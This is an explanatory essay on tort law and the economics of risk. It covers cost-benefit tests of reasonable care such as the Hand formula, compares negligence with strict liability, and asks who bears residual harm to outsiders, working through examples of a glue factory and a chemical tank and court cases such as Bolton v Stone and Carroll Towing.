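# Cost-Benefit Tests of Reasonable Risk and the People Who Never Agreed to Bear It

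## Two questions about a risky act: may it be done, and who pays if it goes wrong

In countries whose legal systems descend from England's, tort law determines when an injured person can make someone else pay for the injury. Most tort theorists write about accidents, and much of their argument is about what makes a risk reasonable. The question arises for anyone who endangers other people while doing something useful, from driving a car to releasing a frontier model (an AI model at or near the limit of current general capability). Under the cost-benefit test used by economists and many judges, a risk is reasonable if avoiding it would cost more than the expected harm avoided, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Lawyers call an algebraic version of this test the Hand formula. The test compares totals, and according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, this kind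 of reasoning makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same advantage.

Suppose a company makes glue near some houses, and its process can release a toxic fume that would do 100 units of harm to a neighbour. With no precautions, the chance of a release in any year is 15%. A filter costing 3 units a year cuts the chance to 10%, which reduces the expected harm by 5 units. A better filter costs 6 units a year and cuts the chance only to 8%, so the company would spend 3 more units to prevent 2 more units of expected harm. It buys the cheaper filter, as the cost-benefit test recommends. One night the fume escapes anyway, and a neighbour falls seriously ill.

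The figures come from a worked example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* by the legal economist Shavell (2002), who uses it to make the point that the best level of care is often not the level with the fewest accidents. The 10% chance of a release is the company's residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after it has taken every precaution the test requires. Residual risk doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake, since at these odds a company that follows the test perfectly will still have a release about once in ten years.

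### Conduct and loss

The first question, about conduct, is whether the company was entitled to run its factory this way. It is a question about risk imposition, which means acting in a way that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. The company imposes a risk on its neighbours in the nine years without an escape as much as in the tenth. The second question, about loss, is who should bear the 100 units now that the fume has escaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* treats these as the two basic questions of tort law: how people may treat each other, and whose problem it is when things go wrong. Simons (2008), a legal scholar, keeps them apart even for those who care how risks are distributed across a population. The distribution of a risk may affect whether anyone should be allowed to impose it and, separately, whether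 the victim should be compensated.

Courts have two main rules for deciding who bears the loss. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if the risk was unreasonable or the care inadequate. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. In the glue example, the company buys the cheaper filter under either rule. Under strict liability, its yearly costs (filter plus expected payouts) are 15 with no filter, 13 with the cheaper one and 14 with the better one. Under negligence, if the courts treat the cheaper filter as adequate care, it spends 3 on that filter and owes nothing. The neighbours are equally safe under both rules, but the choice of rule determines who bears the remaining 10 units of expected harm. The cost-benefit test justifies the filter but doesn't settle who bears that harm.

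Negligence has been the ordinary rule for accidents in American law since the nineteenth century. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in 1881 that a loss from accident should lie where it falls, because making a blameless person pay for it offends the sense of justice. Strict liability still applies in a few cases, including harm from wild animals and from "abnormally dangerous" activities. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, sets two conditions for such activities. The activity must create a highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

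Since conduct and loss are separate questions, the answers can combine in four ways.

| | The injurer pays | The injurer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking the risk was permissible** | A firm blasts rock with every care, a fragment hits a neighbour's house, and the firm pays for the repair | A cricket ball leaves a well-run ground and injures a woman in the road, and she bears the loss |
| **Taking the risk was wrong** | A builder neglects his truck, a tyre bursts, and he pays the cyclist he hits | A driver speeds recklessly through a town and happens to hit nobody |

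On 9 August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, in the north of England, when a batsman on the neighbouring cricket ground hit a ball over the fence. It travelled just under 100 yards and struck her. In the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Porter recalled evidence that about six balls had reached the road in 38 years, and he and his colleagues found that the club had not been negligent. He relied on the chance being small and did not consider what a higher fence would cost, so the case is related to the cost-benefit test but does not apply it. Lord Radcliffe saw nothing unfair in making the club compensate her, but he decided for the club because negligence is concerned with culpability and the club had done nothing culpable. Miss Stone also had to pay the club's costs in both appeals, although the club seems to have let her keep the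 damages she had won in the court below, according to The New Oxford Companion to Law's *Bolton v Stone (1951)*. The decision still stands, and the English High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reported.

The reckless driver in the last cell pays nothing because there is no loss. But even when a wrongful act does cause a loss, the victim may have to bear it. Some legal systems, for example, have allowed a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless injurer pays nothing if the victim was also careless.

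People without legal training also seem to separate whether someone acted wrongly from whether he should pay for the harm, though not perfectly. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues (2014) gave 84 people, mostly undergraduates, a story about a man who made glue in a rented garage. A toxic chemical escaped and a neighbour had a stroke. In one version the owner had been careless; in the other a part had failed through no fault of his. When the garage stood among homes, 88% of participants would have made the blameless owner pay the medical costs, and 100% the careless one. When it stood among other factories, the figures were 61% and 95%. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish, depended much more on the owner's conduct. They averaged 3.90 for the careless owner and 2.15 for the blameless one, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum).

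These percentages probably overstate support for liability without fault. Participants rated the owner's conduct, on average, about halfway between innocent and negligent, so some of them may have held him liable for a fault they suspected. Support was much lower in the researchers' other experiments. Most participants imposed no liability on a private person who did something ordinary in an appropriate place and exposed others only to the sort of risk they exposed him to.

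Some philosophers would say that the table separates the two questions too cleanly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* distinguishes committing a wrong, which means breaching a duty to someone, from acting wrongfully, which means acting without justification or excuse. A motorist has a duty not to harm people by driving carelessly, while a blaster has a duty not to harm people by blasting, however carefully it is done. So a careful blaster whose rock hits a house has committed a wrong against the owner, even though the blaster need not be blamed for it. On this view, the blaster still pays because of a breach of duty, but it doesn't follow that the blasting should not have happened.

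### Before the event and after it

Much of the disagreement about careful injurers arises because people judge the same act from different points in time. Judging an act ex ante means judging it before anyone knows who will be harmed, while judging it ex post means taking the position of those who have been harmed.

Suppose a hundred households live within reach of the glue factory, all equally exposed, and a release would hurt only one of them. Ex ante, each household has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hurt each year. Its expected annual loss is 0.1 units, which is small enough that the household might not worry about it. Ex post, after a release, one household has lost 100 units and the other ninety-nine have lost nothing.

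The company had only the ex ante facts when it made its choice. Fried argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that the harm itself cannot distinguish good risk imposition from bad, and that anyone who thinks it can has confused the ex ante and ex post views of the same conduct. A reckless driver who gets home safely and one who hits a pedestrian drove the same way. The question of who pays is different because in an ordinary lawsuit it comes up only ex post, when there is an identified victim with bills. It is harder to decide how much weight that victim's loss should get beforehand, when everyone can predict that there will be a victim but nobody can say who, and philosophers disagree about it.

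### Who counts as an outsider

The neighbour in the glue case is an outsider, meaning someone exposed to a risk who does not run the activity, buy from it or agree to the exposure. A customer, such as a carpet fitter who thinks the glue dangerous, can refuse to buy it or ask for a lower price, and if enough fitters do so, the lower price will partly compensate them in advance. This depends on the fitters knowing about the danger, which is often doubtful, but they at least have a sale in which to raise it, and the neighbour does not. In theory the company could buy the agreement of everyone it puts at risk, but nobody can bargain with all the people whom their driving or products might injure, or with everyone who might injure them. Shavell therefore analyses harm to strangers and harm to customers separately, and had already treated accidents between sellers and strangers on their own in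 *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980).

Participants also differ from outsiders because they chose to take part. In 1932 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against a Lieutenant Hall, a spectator hurt when two racing cars collided at the Brooklands track. According to *Accidents at Sport*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the judges held that spectators watch at their own risk so long as the promoters take reasonable care. Lord Justice Greer added that people watching cricket do not expect to sit in a cage for fear of the ball. Even the purest form of strict liability, as Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* describes it, does not cover victims who knowingly and voluntarily took on the hazard. Miss Stone was in the road outside her own front door, not watching the cricket.

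It can be unclear whether someone has agreed to a risk. The Cheetham club had played on its ground since about 1864, and the houses in Miss Stone's road went up in 1910, so anyone who moved there could have found out about the cricket. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, showed little sympathy for such residents in a case about a chemical spill at a rail yard, comparing people who build homes beside a busy yard to people who build them between airport runways. But knowing about a risk is not the same as agreeing to it, and a family may live near a factory because it can't afford to live anywhere else. How far such a choice counts as consent is disputed.

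Most outsiders also benefit from the activities that endanger them. They walk on glued carpets and eat food delivered by lorry. A New York court relied a good deal on this benefit in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), after a steam boiler at a paper company exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. Judge Earl wrote that factories, dams and railways lie at the basis of civilisation, and that the neighbour is compensated "by the general good, in which he shares", and by the right to put the same things on his own land. The jury had found the paper company negligent but not the two individual defendants, and the court refused to hold those two liable without proof of negligence. Nearly everybody in an industrial society does share in the general good, but the neighbour's share may not come close to the price of a wrecked building, and the boiler's owners usually have a larger share.

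### Four answers

Suppose the company passes the cost-benefit test and an outsider is hurt. Three of the main answers accept that the company was entitled to run the factory but disagree about who should bear the loss. Posner argues that the company owes nothing, because the risk was worth taking and a payment would only move money from one party to the other. Shavell's work supports payment as an incentive, because a company that must pay for every accident will think about how much glue to make as well as how carefully to make it. Others regard payment as a matter of fairness or right. Keating (2001), in *Enterprise Liability*, gives the fairness version, that those who profit from imposing a risk should bear the cost of its accidents. The rights version is that the injury infringed a right of the victim's that the benefits to other people did not cancel. The fourth and most demanding answer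 is that nobody may impose a risk on outsiders without their consent, so the company should have had its neighbours' agreement before it made any glue.

Hardly anyone holds that last view about every risk, since it would rule out driving to work. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, treats it as obvious that some risks require consent and others do not, and that in at least some cases a person who imposes a risk must compensate anyone it harms.

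## The cost-benefit test of reasonable care

Posner's answer, that a careful company owes its neighbours nothing, depends on whether we can say how much care is enough. The best-known test comes from a case about an unattended barge.

### A barge and a formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. A tug called the *Carroll* came to fetch a barge from the next pier. The tug's deckhand and a harbour master employed by the shipping line that had chartered it adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines, then cast off another line that blocked the way. The *Anna C* broke loose from the pier, and all six barges drifted away. She struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank. The bargee, the man employed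 to look after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke loose and later made up a story to explain his absence.

The Conners company, which owned the barge, wanted full damages from the firms that had mishandled the lines. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, allowed it full damages for the collision but only two thirds for the sinking, because it should have had a man on board during working hours. Hand first considered a barge owner's duty to other vessels, which he wrote depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

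Hand put no numbers on any of these. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and he weighed that danger against the bargee's freedom to go ashore, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He had just reviewed thirteen earlier decisions, most of them about absent bargees, and found no general rule in them, and he confined his own ruling to daytime working hours in a busy wartime harbour. He was using the formula to judge how well a company had looked after its own property. The court allowed the United States' claim for the lost flour in full, and the bargee's absence reduced only what the barge's owner could recover.

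### The next precaution

Economists restate the formula in marginal terms. In their version, reasonable care means adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose a company stores a toxic chemical in a tank beside a village. Each year there is a 1% chance of a leak that would do the villagers $10 million of harm, so their expected loss is $100,000 a year. An alarm would cost $40,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected loss by $50,000 a year, so reasonable care requires the alarm. Adding a containment wall would cost a further $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected loss by only another $40,000 a year, so the company may do without the wall.

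| | Yearly cost of precautions | Villagers' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No precautions** | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Alarm** | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| **Alarm and wall** | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |

The marginal test can give a different answer from a comparison of totals. If the wall cost $45,000, the alarm and wall together would cost $85,000 and remove $90,000 of expected loss, so the pair would pass on totals. The wall would still fail the marginal test because it would cost $5,000 more than the expected loss it removed. Neither test accounts for the company's activity level, in this case how much of the chemical it stores.

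With the alarm in place, the villagers still face an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If the tank leaks anyway, a court that applies the test under a negligence rule will award them nothing.

Posner defended this result in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), and a 1976 law review note, *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence*, quotes the core of his argument. Making the company liable for leaks would not get the wall built, because a profit-maximising company would rather pay damages averaging $40,000 a year than spend $60,000 to avoid them. Building the wall would also make society poorer. The alarm costs less than the harm it would prevent, so the law makes a company without one liable, which gives the company a financial reason to install it. Posner concluded that the main function of the fault system may be to produce rules that, if people follow them, lead to roughly the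 efficient level of accidents and safety.

He also suggested that people's indignation at careless injurers is at bottom indignation at waste. If so, judges need not decide whether negligence law exists to deter, to compensate or to punish, because they would weigh the same costs and benefits in any case. The 1976 note calls deterrence a likelier motive than this indignation, and waste seems an odd explanation for people's anger at a driver who speeds past a school.

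The American Law Institute adopted a looser version in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. Under section 3, a person is negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. These are Hand's P, L and B, but the section does not require courts to multiply them, and the word "primary" implies that courts may consider other factors.

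### Adding up across people

The company would pay for the wall and the villagers would get the protection, but the test compares the cost and the benefit as if both fell to one person. A farmer could do the same calculation when deciding whether to put a wall round a tank that endangered only his own house.

Economists call this standard the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. A change is efficient by this criterion if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Leaving out the wall saves the company $60,000 a year and costs the villagers $40,000 in expected harm, so the company could pay them $40,000 and keep $20,000. Leaving it out therefore meets the criterion whether or not the company pays. A stricter standard, Pareto improvement, requires that nobody end up worse off, and the company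 would meet it only if it paid the villagers.

The answer is also the same however the loss is spread. The company may omit the wall whether a leak would cost a thousand villagers $10,000 each or one family the whole $10 million. Defenders of efficiency sometimes reply that people who lose under one decision gain under others, so nearly everyone does better over a lifetime under efficient rules. That is plausible for motorists, who endanger each other all the time, but much less plausible for people who live beside a tank and own nothing comparably dangerous.

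The 1976 note traces the reasoning behind adding up risks and benefits to Jeremy Bentham and Adam Smith. According to the note, this reasoning assumes that all the risks and benefits people care about are comparable and that someone can put numbers on them. Neither assumption is true in general, by the note's account, though economists and policymakers still make both for economic activity. A test can keep Hand's three variables without the adding. Keating (2020), in *Fair Precaution*, compares what the people imposing a risk stand to gain with what the people exposed to it stand to lose, according to how urgent each interest is, and gives some priority to avoiding harm.

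### Whose costs count

The company may pass some of the $60,000 for the wall on to customers as higher prices. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of research on jurors, notes that the cost of a precaution normally includes its cost to society, such as the loss of useful products or of better safety measures that the company can no longer afford. People who think of the cost only as lost profit will be harder on a company that declines to pay it.

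Viscusi (2015) writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that if manufacturers built every car to be as safe as a tank, there would be fewer deaths, but cars would cost more, burn more fuel and do more damage to the environment. He holds that a company should provide the level of safety that fully informed consumers would choose. Car buyers pay for the extra safety and get most of it, so it makes sense to ask what they would choose. But the chemical company's customers would pay for a wall that protects the villagers, so their choice is little evidence of what the villagers are owed.

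### The price of a life

If a leak might kill someone, L has to include a price for a death. Regulators usually derive it from wages. Suppose workers get an extra $910 a year for a job that carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. Ten thousand such workers together receive $9.1 million a year, and on average one of them dies. Economists call the $9.1 million the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2015. Court awards for a death are much lower because they mainly replace what the family has lost, chiefly earnings, which come to roughly a tenth of that value.

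The value placed on a life can reverse the result. In 1973 an engineer wrote a memo for General Motors on deaths from fuel fires in its cars. He valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In a later lawsuit the plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, so on the memo's figures the change was not worth making. Viscusi recalculated the benefit using $7 million per death and got $77 a car. His comparison overstates the gap because it sets a figure in 2000 dollars against one from 1973, and prices had roughly quadrupled in between. But even after dividing by four, the benefit is more than twice the cost.

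In the tank example, suppose a leak would kill one villager and do no other harm. The wall cuts the yearly chance of that death by 0.4 percentage points, which at $9.1 million per death is worth $36,400, so the company may still leave it out. Some studies of wages put the value for some workers at $20 million or more. At $20 million the same reduction is worth $80,000, and reasonable care requires the wall, as it does at any value above $15 million.

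Wage data are also a doubtful guide to the value outsiders put on their lives. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so they have in some sense accepted the pay offered for the risk. Villagers have not sorted themselves this way, and Viscusi acknowledges that those who value safety most will lose out if the law compensates them at the average.

People also value a risk differently depending on whether someone proposes to remove it or add it. In a study of household chemicals that Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 a bottle for an insecticide that cut their risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers proposed a reformulated product that added a risk of only 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Viscusi would keep using the standard value unless someone could show that this reluctance was more than an overreaction.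 The villagers might answer that the tank takes away safety they already had, so the relevant price is what they would accept to give it up.

### When nobody knows the odds

Hand himself doubted that anyone could measure these quantities. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), seven years before the barge case, he called the factors "practically not susceptible of any quantitative estimate". The probability is often the hardest to estimate. Suppose the company's engineers are sure that the wall would remove four fifths of whatever risk the alarm leaves, but are less sure how large that risk is. If it is 0.5% a year, the wall is not worth its cost. If it is 0.75%, the wall breaks even, and above that the test requires it. Those risks amount to one leak every 200 years and one every 133 years on average, and no company has records long enough to tell them apart.

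The test also has a theoretical difficulty. A single act has many possible consequences, so a careful person should multiply the size of each by its probability and add up the results. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence* points out that the total may be infinite unless the probability of a harm falls fast enough as its size increases. A court could ignore harms below some minimum probability, but it would not want to ignore a very large accident just because it was very unlikely. The minimum would therefore have to vary with the size of the harm, and nobody has said how.

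The note concludes that the formula has practical meaning only after the event, but people judge probabilities badly then. In one experiment that Feigenson reviews, a railway wanted to carry toxic herbicides along a mountain track that safety officials had declared hazardous. A third of the participants asked before any accident would have kept the railway off the track, while two thirds of those who learned that a spill had happened wanted to impose punitive damages. The two groups received somewhat different information, which weakens the comparison, but many other studies have found the same bias.

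### Whether judges and juries reason this way

Posner offered the formula as a description of the law as well as a recommendation. For his 1972 article he read some 1,500 American appellate decisions from 1875 to 1905 and thought they broadly fitted it. The legal scholar Richard Wright disagreed in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003). He went through the opinions Hand and Posner had written as judges and argued that the formula seldom decided even those cases. In Wright's view, the care that courts demand depends on who is at risk and for whose benefit. Someone who endangers others for his own gain has to meet a higher standard than someone who endangers only himself, and a formula that adds up everyone's gains and losses cannot reflect that distinction.

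Defenders have replied that judges can follow the formula without citing it. Stephen Gilles had already accepted, in *The Invisible Hand Formula* (1994), that juries usually hear only about a "reasonable person", but argued that a reasonable person strikes this sort of balance. Posner's claim, too, was mainly about the results that the rules produce, so the absence of algebra from the opinions does not refute it. But if any sensible verdict counts as implicit use of the formula, it is hard to say what evidence would show that judges do not use it. *Carroll Towing* itself fits either reading, since Hand could have reached the same result without the formula, from the bargee's long and unexcused absence.

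Courts openly balance costs and benefits in many American cases about defective products. Rothstein and Coleman (2022), in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*, give the example of a jury that might weigh the risk of injury from a lawnmower without a safety guard against the mower's lower price, lighter weight and easier handling.

Juries do not always accept such reasoning. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a drunk driver hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind and six people suffered severe burns. The 1973 memo was part of the evidence, and one juror complained that the company treated people like numbers. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) reports an experiment on whether jurors punish companies merely for doing such an analysis. Each of 489 people eligible for jury service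 read one version of a story about a car with a faulty electrical system. A redesign would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company had not made the change, and a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up experiment with 206 people tested two more versions.

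| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| **Made no analysis** | 85% | $1 million |
| **Valued a life at $800,000** | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
| **Valued a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did** | No lower | $10 million |
| **Made an analysis but ignored it (follow-up)** | 89% | $3 million |
| **Explained how such analyses had improved its cars (follow-up)** | 76% | $1 million |

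The redesign cost $4 million for each life saved, more than the regulator's figure of $3 million, so it failed the cost-benefit test. Yet the company that used the regulator's figure received the largest penalty. Viscusi thinks jurors treated the $3 million as a figure their awards should exceed. They also paid little attention to what safety would cost. In another version, the redesign cost only $1 million for each life saved, so the test would have required it, and 92% of jurors favoured punitive damages. That was not much above the 85% for the company that the test would have excused.

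These results are weaker evidence than the medians suggest. The participants never decided whether the company had been negligent. They learned from the story that a court had awarded compensation and that the company had since changed its design, either of which might have implied fault. Feigenson notes that the effect on the size of awards fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to a few enormous awards, was only one and a half times as high when the company had done an analysis. He also notes that ExxonMobil paid for part of the research in the book that reprinted the study. Some participants may have been thinking of the Ford Pinto, with its notorious fuel tank. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the outcry over Ford's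 decision, based on a cost-benefit analysis, not to spend eleven dollars a car on a safer design.

Viscusi regards the jurors' reaction as a mistake, but it might reflect a different view of what people owe each other. In another of his experiments, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The versions ranged from a 1 in 10 chance of $15,000 in damage to a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would kill 290 people, but the expected loss was always $1,500. Across the versions, 84% of participants favoured punitive damages, although the airline was not even negligent on the cost-benefit test. Feigenson suggests that they may think a company should take any practicable precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk, which is a stricter standard than cost-benefit. About 30% of the roughly 90 judges who considered the same stories favoured punitive damages,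 though 69% did in the version that risked 290 deaths.

Viscusi's remedy is a legal safe harbour for companies that analyse risks using the government's methods and value of life. A company could use its analysis to defend a decision that had passed the test, and the injured person could not raise the analysis separately. If jurors are simply bad at arithmetic, this would remove a penalty for thinking carefully about safety. If Feigenson is right about jurors, it would also stop them from hearing evidence they have good reason to consider.

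## The efficiency case for and against making careful risk-takers pay

A court that applies the cost-benefit test under negligence expects the chemical company to install the alarm, but it does not ask whether the tank is worth having. Suppose the tank earns a profit of $30,000 a year after the company has paid for the alarm, while the villagers still face an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The tank then leaves everyone, taken together, $20,000 a year worse off. Under negligence the company owes the villagers nothing and keeps the tank. Under strict liability it would expect to pay them $50,000 a year, more than the tank earns, so it would close the tank.

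Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* gives the standard version of the main economic argument for making careful people pay, using a model short enough to follow step by step.

### Care and activity

Shavell's injurer chooses how careful to be (x) and how much of the activity to do (y). Each unit of activity causes an expected harm of l(x), which falls as care rises. The injurer's own benefit from the activity, after the cost of care, is a(x, y). Shavell assumes at first that only the injurer can affect the risk. Social welfare is then the injurer's benefit minus the victims' expected losses:

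W = a(x, y) − y·l(x)

Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, so his payoff is a(x, y) − y·l(x). Because this equals social welfare, an injurer who maximizes his own payoff chooses both the efficient level of care and the efficient level of activity.

Under negligence an injurer will normally take due care. The chemical company would save $40,000 by leaving out the alarm but would then owe an expected $100,000. Once he has met the standard, the injurer considers only his own benefit, a(x, y), and not the harm. He therefore increases the activity until one more unit brings him no benefit, although he ought to stop when one more unit would bring him less benefit than the harm it causes. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim, since he gets something from the trip and would not have to pay for any harm to pedestrians.

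A court could in principle include the activity level in its standard of care, but it would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much of a chemical an industry ought to store. Anything else courts leave out of the standard causes the same problem. Shavell mentions research into safer technology, which a company will neglect if courts never consider how much it did. Strict liability avoids the problem because the payment depends only on the harm.

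Courts could also curb excess risky activity by demanding more care than the cost-benefit test does. In Shavell's model, the best standard under negligence is higher than the efficient level of care. Suppose a court insisted on the $60,000 wall. The company would lose money whether it built the wall or left it out and paid for leaks, so it would close the tank. A company whose tank earned $120,000 would leave out the wall, because paying the villagers an expected $50,000 a year is cheaper, and it would in effect be strictly liable.

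### Why it matters that the villagers are not customers

The efficiency argument for making careful risk-takers pay is weaker when the victims are the injurer's customers. A restaurant that takes every proper precaution will still occasionally give a customer food poisoning, and under a negligence rule it owes that customer nothing. But customers who know the risk consider it along with the menu price when they decide how often to eat out, so the restaurant sells the efficient number of meals.

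Everything then depends on what customers know. Shavell works through the possibilities for a competitive market in which only sellers can affect the risk.

| What customers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each seller's risk** | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| **Only the average risk** | Efficient | Efficient | Inefficient |
| **Neither, and they misjudge the average** | Efficient | Inefficient | Inefficient |

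If customers know only the average risk, a restaurant with a cleaner kitchen can't charge more for its meals, so without liability no restaurant would pay for a cleaner kitchen. If customers misjudge the average risk, a negligence rule keeps kitchens clean, but people eat out too often or too rarely. Strict liability works whatever customers believe about the risk, because the price of the meal includes the cost of that risk. This holds only for losses that money can compensate. Someone who underestimates the chance of dying from a meal will eat out too often, however much the restaurant would owe their estate.

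Strangers are in a different position from customers. Taxi drivers who take due care owe injured pedestrians nothing under negligence, so fares leave out the danger to pedestrians and people take too many taxis. This is true however well the pedestrians understand the risk. The same applies to the villagers beside the tank. An economist's reason for treating outsiders differently is therefore that prices leave out the risk to them. Whether customers agreed to a risk matters only because agreement usually comes with a price.

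### Benefits the company cannot charge for

Shavell's formula for welfare counts the injurer's benefit and the victims' losses, and the version with a market also counts what customers get from the product. Both versions make the important assumption that nobody else gains.

Suppose the company uses its chemical to treat waste that would otherwise run into a river. Towns downstream get cleaner water worth $40,000 a year to them, but the company cannot charge them for it. The tank now produces $70,000 of benefits, $30,000 to the company and $40,000 to the towns, against $50,000 of expected harm. Society gains a net $20,000 a year, but the company's own finances have not changed.

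| | Company's position under negligence | Company's position under strict liability | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No benefit to the public** | +$30,000, keeps the tank | −$20,000, closes it | −$20,000 |
| **$40,000 of benefit to the public** | +$30,000, keeps the tank | −$20,000, closes it | +$20,000 |

Under strict liability, the company now closes a tank that should stay open. Under negligence it makes the right choice, but only because the harm and the benefit it ignores are roughly the same size. If the water had been worth $10,000, the tank would have been a net loss, and the company would still have kept it open under negligence. The tank breaks even when the public benefit is $20,000, which is the harm minus the profit. Judge Earl remarked in the New York boiler case that the neighbour shares in the general good, but this is relevant to efficiency only if that good is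 large enough to cover such a gap, and he did not try to measure it.

The obvious remedy is to pay the company for the clean water. With a subsidy of $40,000, it could compensate the villagers in full and still make $20,000. So an uncaptured benefit is a reason to subsidise the activity. It is a reason to leave the villagers uncompensated only if no subsidy is available. In that case, the villagers in effect provide the subsidy themselves, by bearing $50,000 of risk so that other people can have cleaner water.

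Reducing the damages is a poor substitute. If the company owed 60% of any harm, it would just break even with the alarm. Without the alarm, it would earn $70,000 and pay an expected $60,000, so it would remove the alarm and come out $10,000 ahead. A court could keep the alarm in place only by charging careless companies in full and careful ones in part, which would mean judging whether each company had been careful, as under negligence.

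### When the victims can also prevent the harm

Pedestrians can reduce accidents by looking before they cross and by walking less. A strict liability rule that always compensates them gives them no financial reason to be careful. The usual remedy is to deny compensation to careless victims. Pedestrians then take due care, but they still have no financial reason to limit how much they walk, so they walk too much. Under negligence, pedestrians bear their own losses and walk the right amount, but drivers drive too much.

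Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm can lead both the injurer and the victim to choose the right activity level. Each chooses the right level only if they bear the whole loss, but the victim bears only what the injurer doesn't pay, so no rule can make both bear all of it.

In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2005) points out that injurers and victims would both behave efficiently if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses. The injurer's incentive comes from having to pay, whether or not the victim receives anything.

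If the money goes to the victim, the choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to control. Shavell uses this to explain why courts apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Keeping a tiger is a distinctive activity that is easy to single out in law, while the people the tiger might bite are going about their ordinary lives. There is little reason to want them to cut back on what they do, and the same is true of most outsiders to a risky activity.

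The efficiency case for strict liability doesn't explain why American courts require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous before they impose it. In *The Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) calls this requirement ill-advised because it exempts hunting, construction and railways however much harm they do. He also argues that its legal pedigree is doubtful.

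Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, had already objected to asking only how to restrain the party that does the damage. Stopping a factory from harming its neighbours harms the factory, he argued, and the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. Increasing the herd from two to three destroys another three tons of crops, worth $3. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. The cost to the cattle-raiser is the same either way, so the herd is the same size under both rules, as long as bargaining costs nothing.

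On the original figures, without the clean water, the villagers could strike a similar bargain. With no right to compensation, they could offer the company between $30,000 and $50,000 a year to close the tank, and both sides would gain. The tank closes under either rule. Under negligence the villagers pay for their own safety, but that makes no difference to efficiency.

A thousand villagers would find such a deal hard to arrange because each would be tempted to let the others pay, so the choice of rule affects what injurers do. Shavell disagrees with writers who concluded from Coase that the idea of harm is ambiguous because an accident needs both parties. He calls this "a misleading piece of folklore". A victim's presence is one more activity level, which may be zero, and an economist can compare the cost of removing the victim with the cost of removing the danger.

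Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, turned that comparison into a rule of thumb in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He took it as axiomatic that accident law should chiefly reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them, and he proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at least expense. If the villagers could move out of range for $20,000 a year, they would be the cheapest avoiders. Under negligence they would have a reason to move, because staying costs them an expected $50,000. But the $20,000 would have to include whatever their homes are worth to them beyond the market price, which the company cannot easily know and has good reason to underestimate. *Liability for Accidents* notes that the idea also works only where one party alone can prevent the whole accident. It is less useful where the best outcome requires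 an alarm on one side and some caution on the other.

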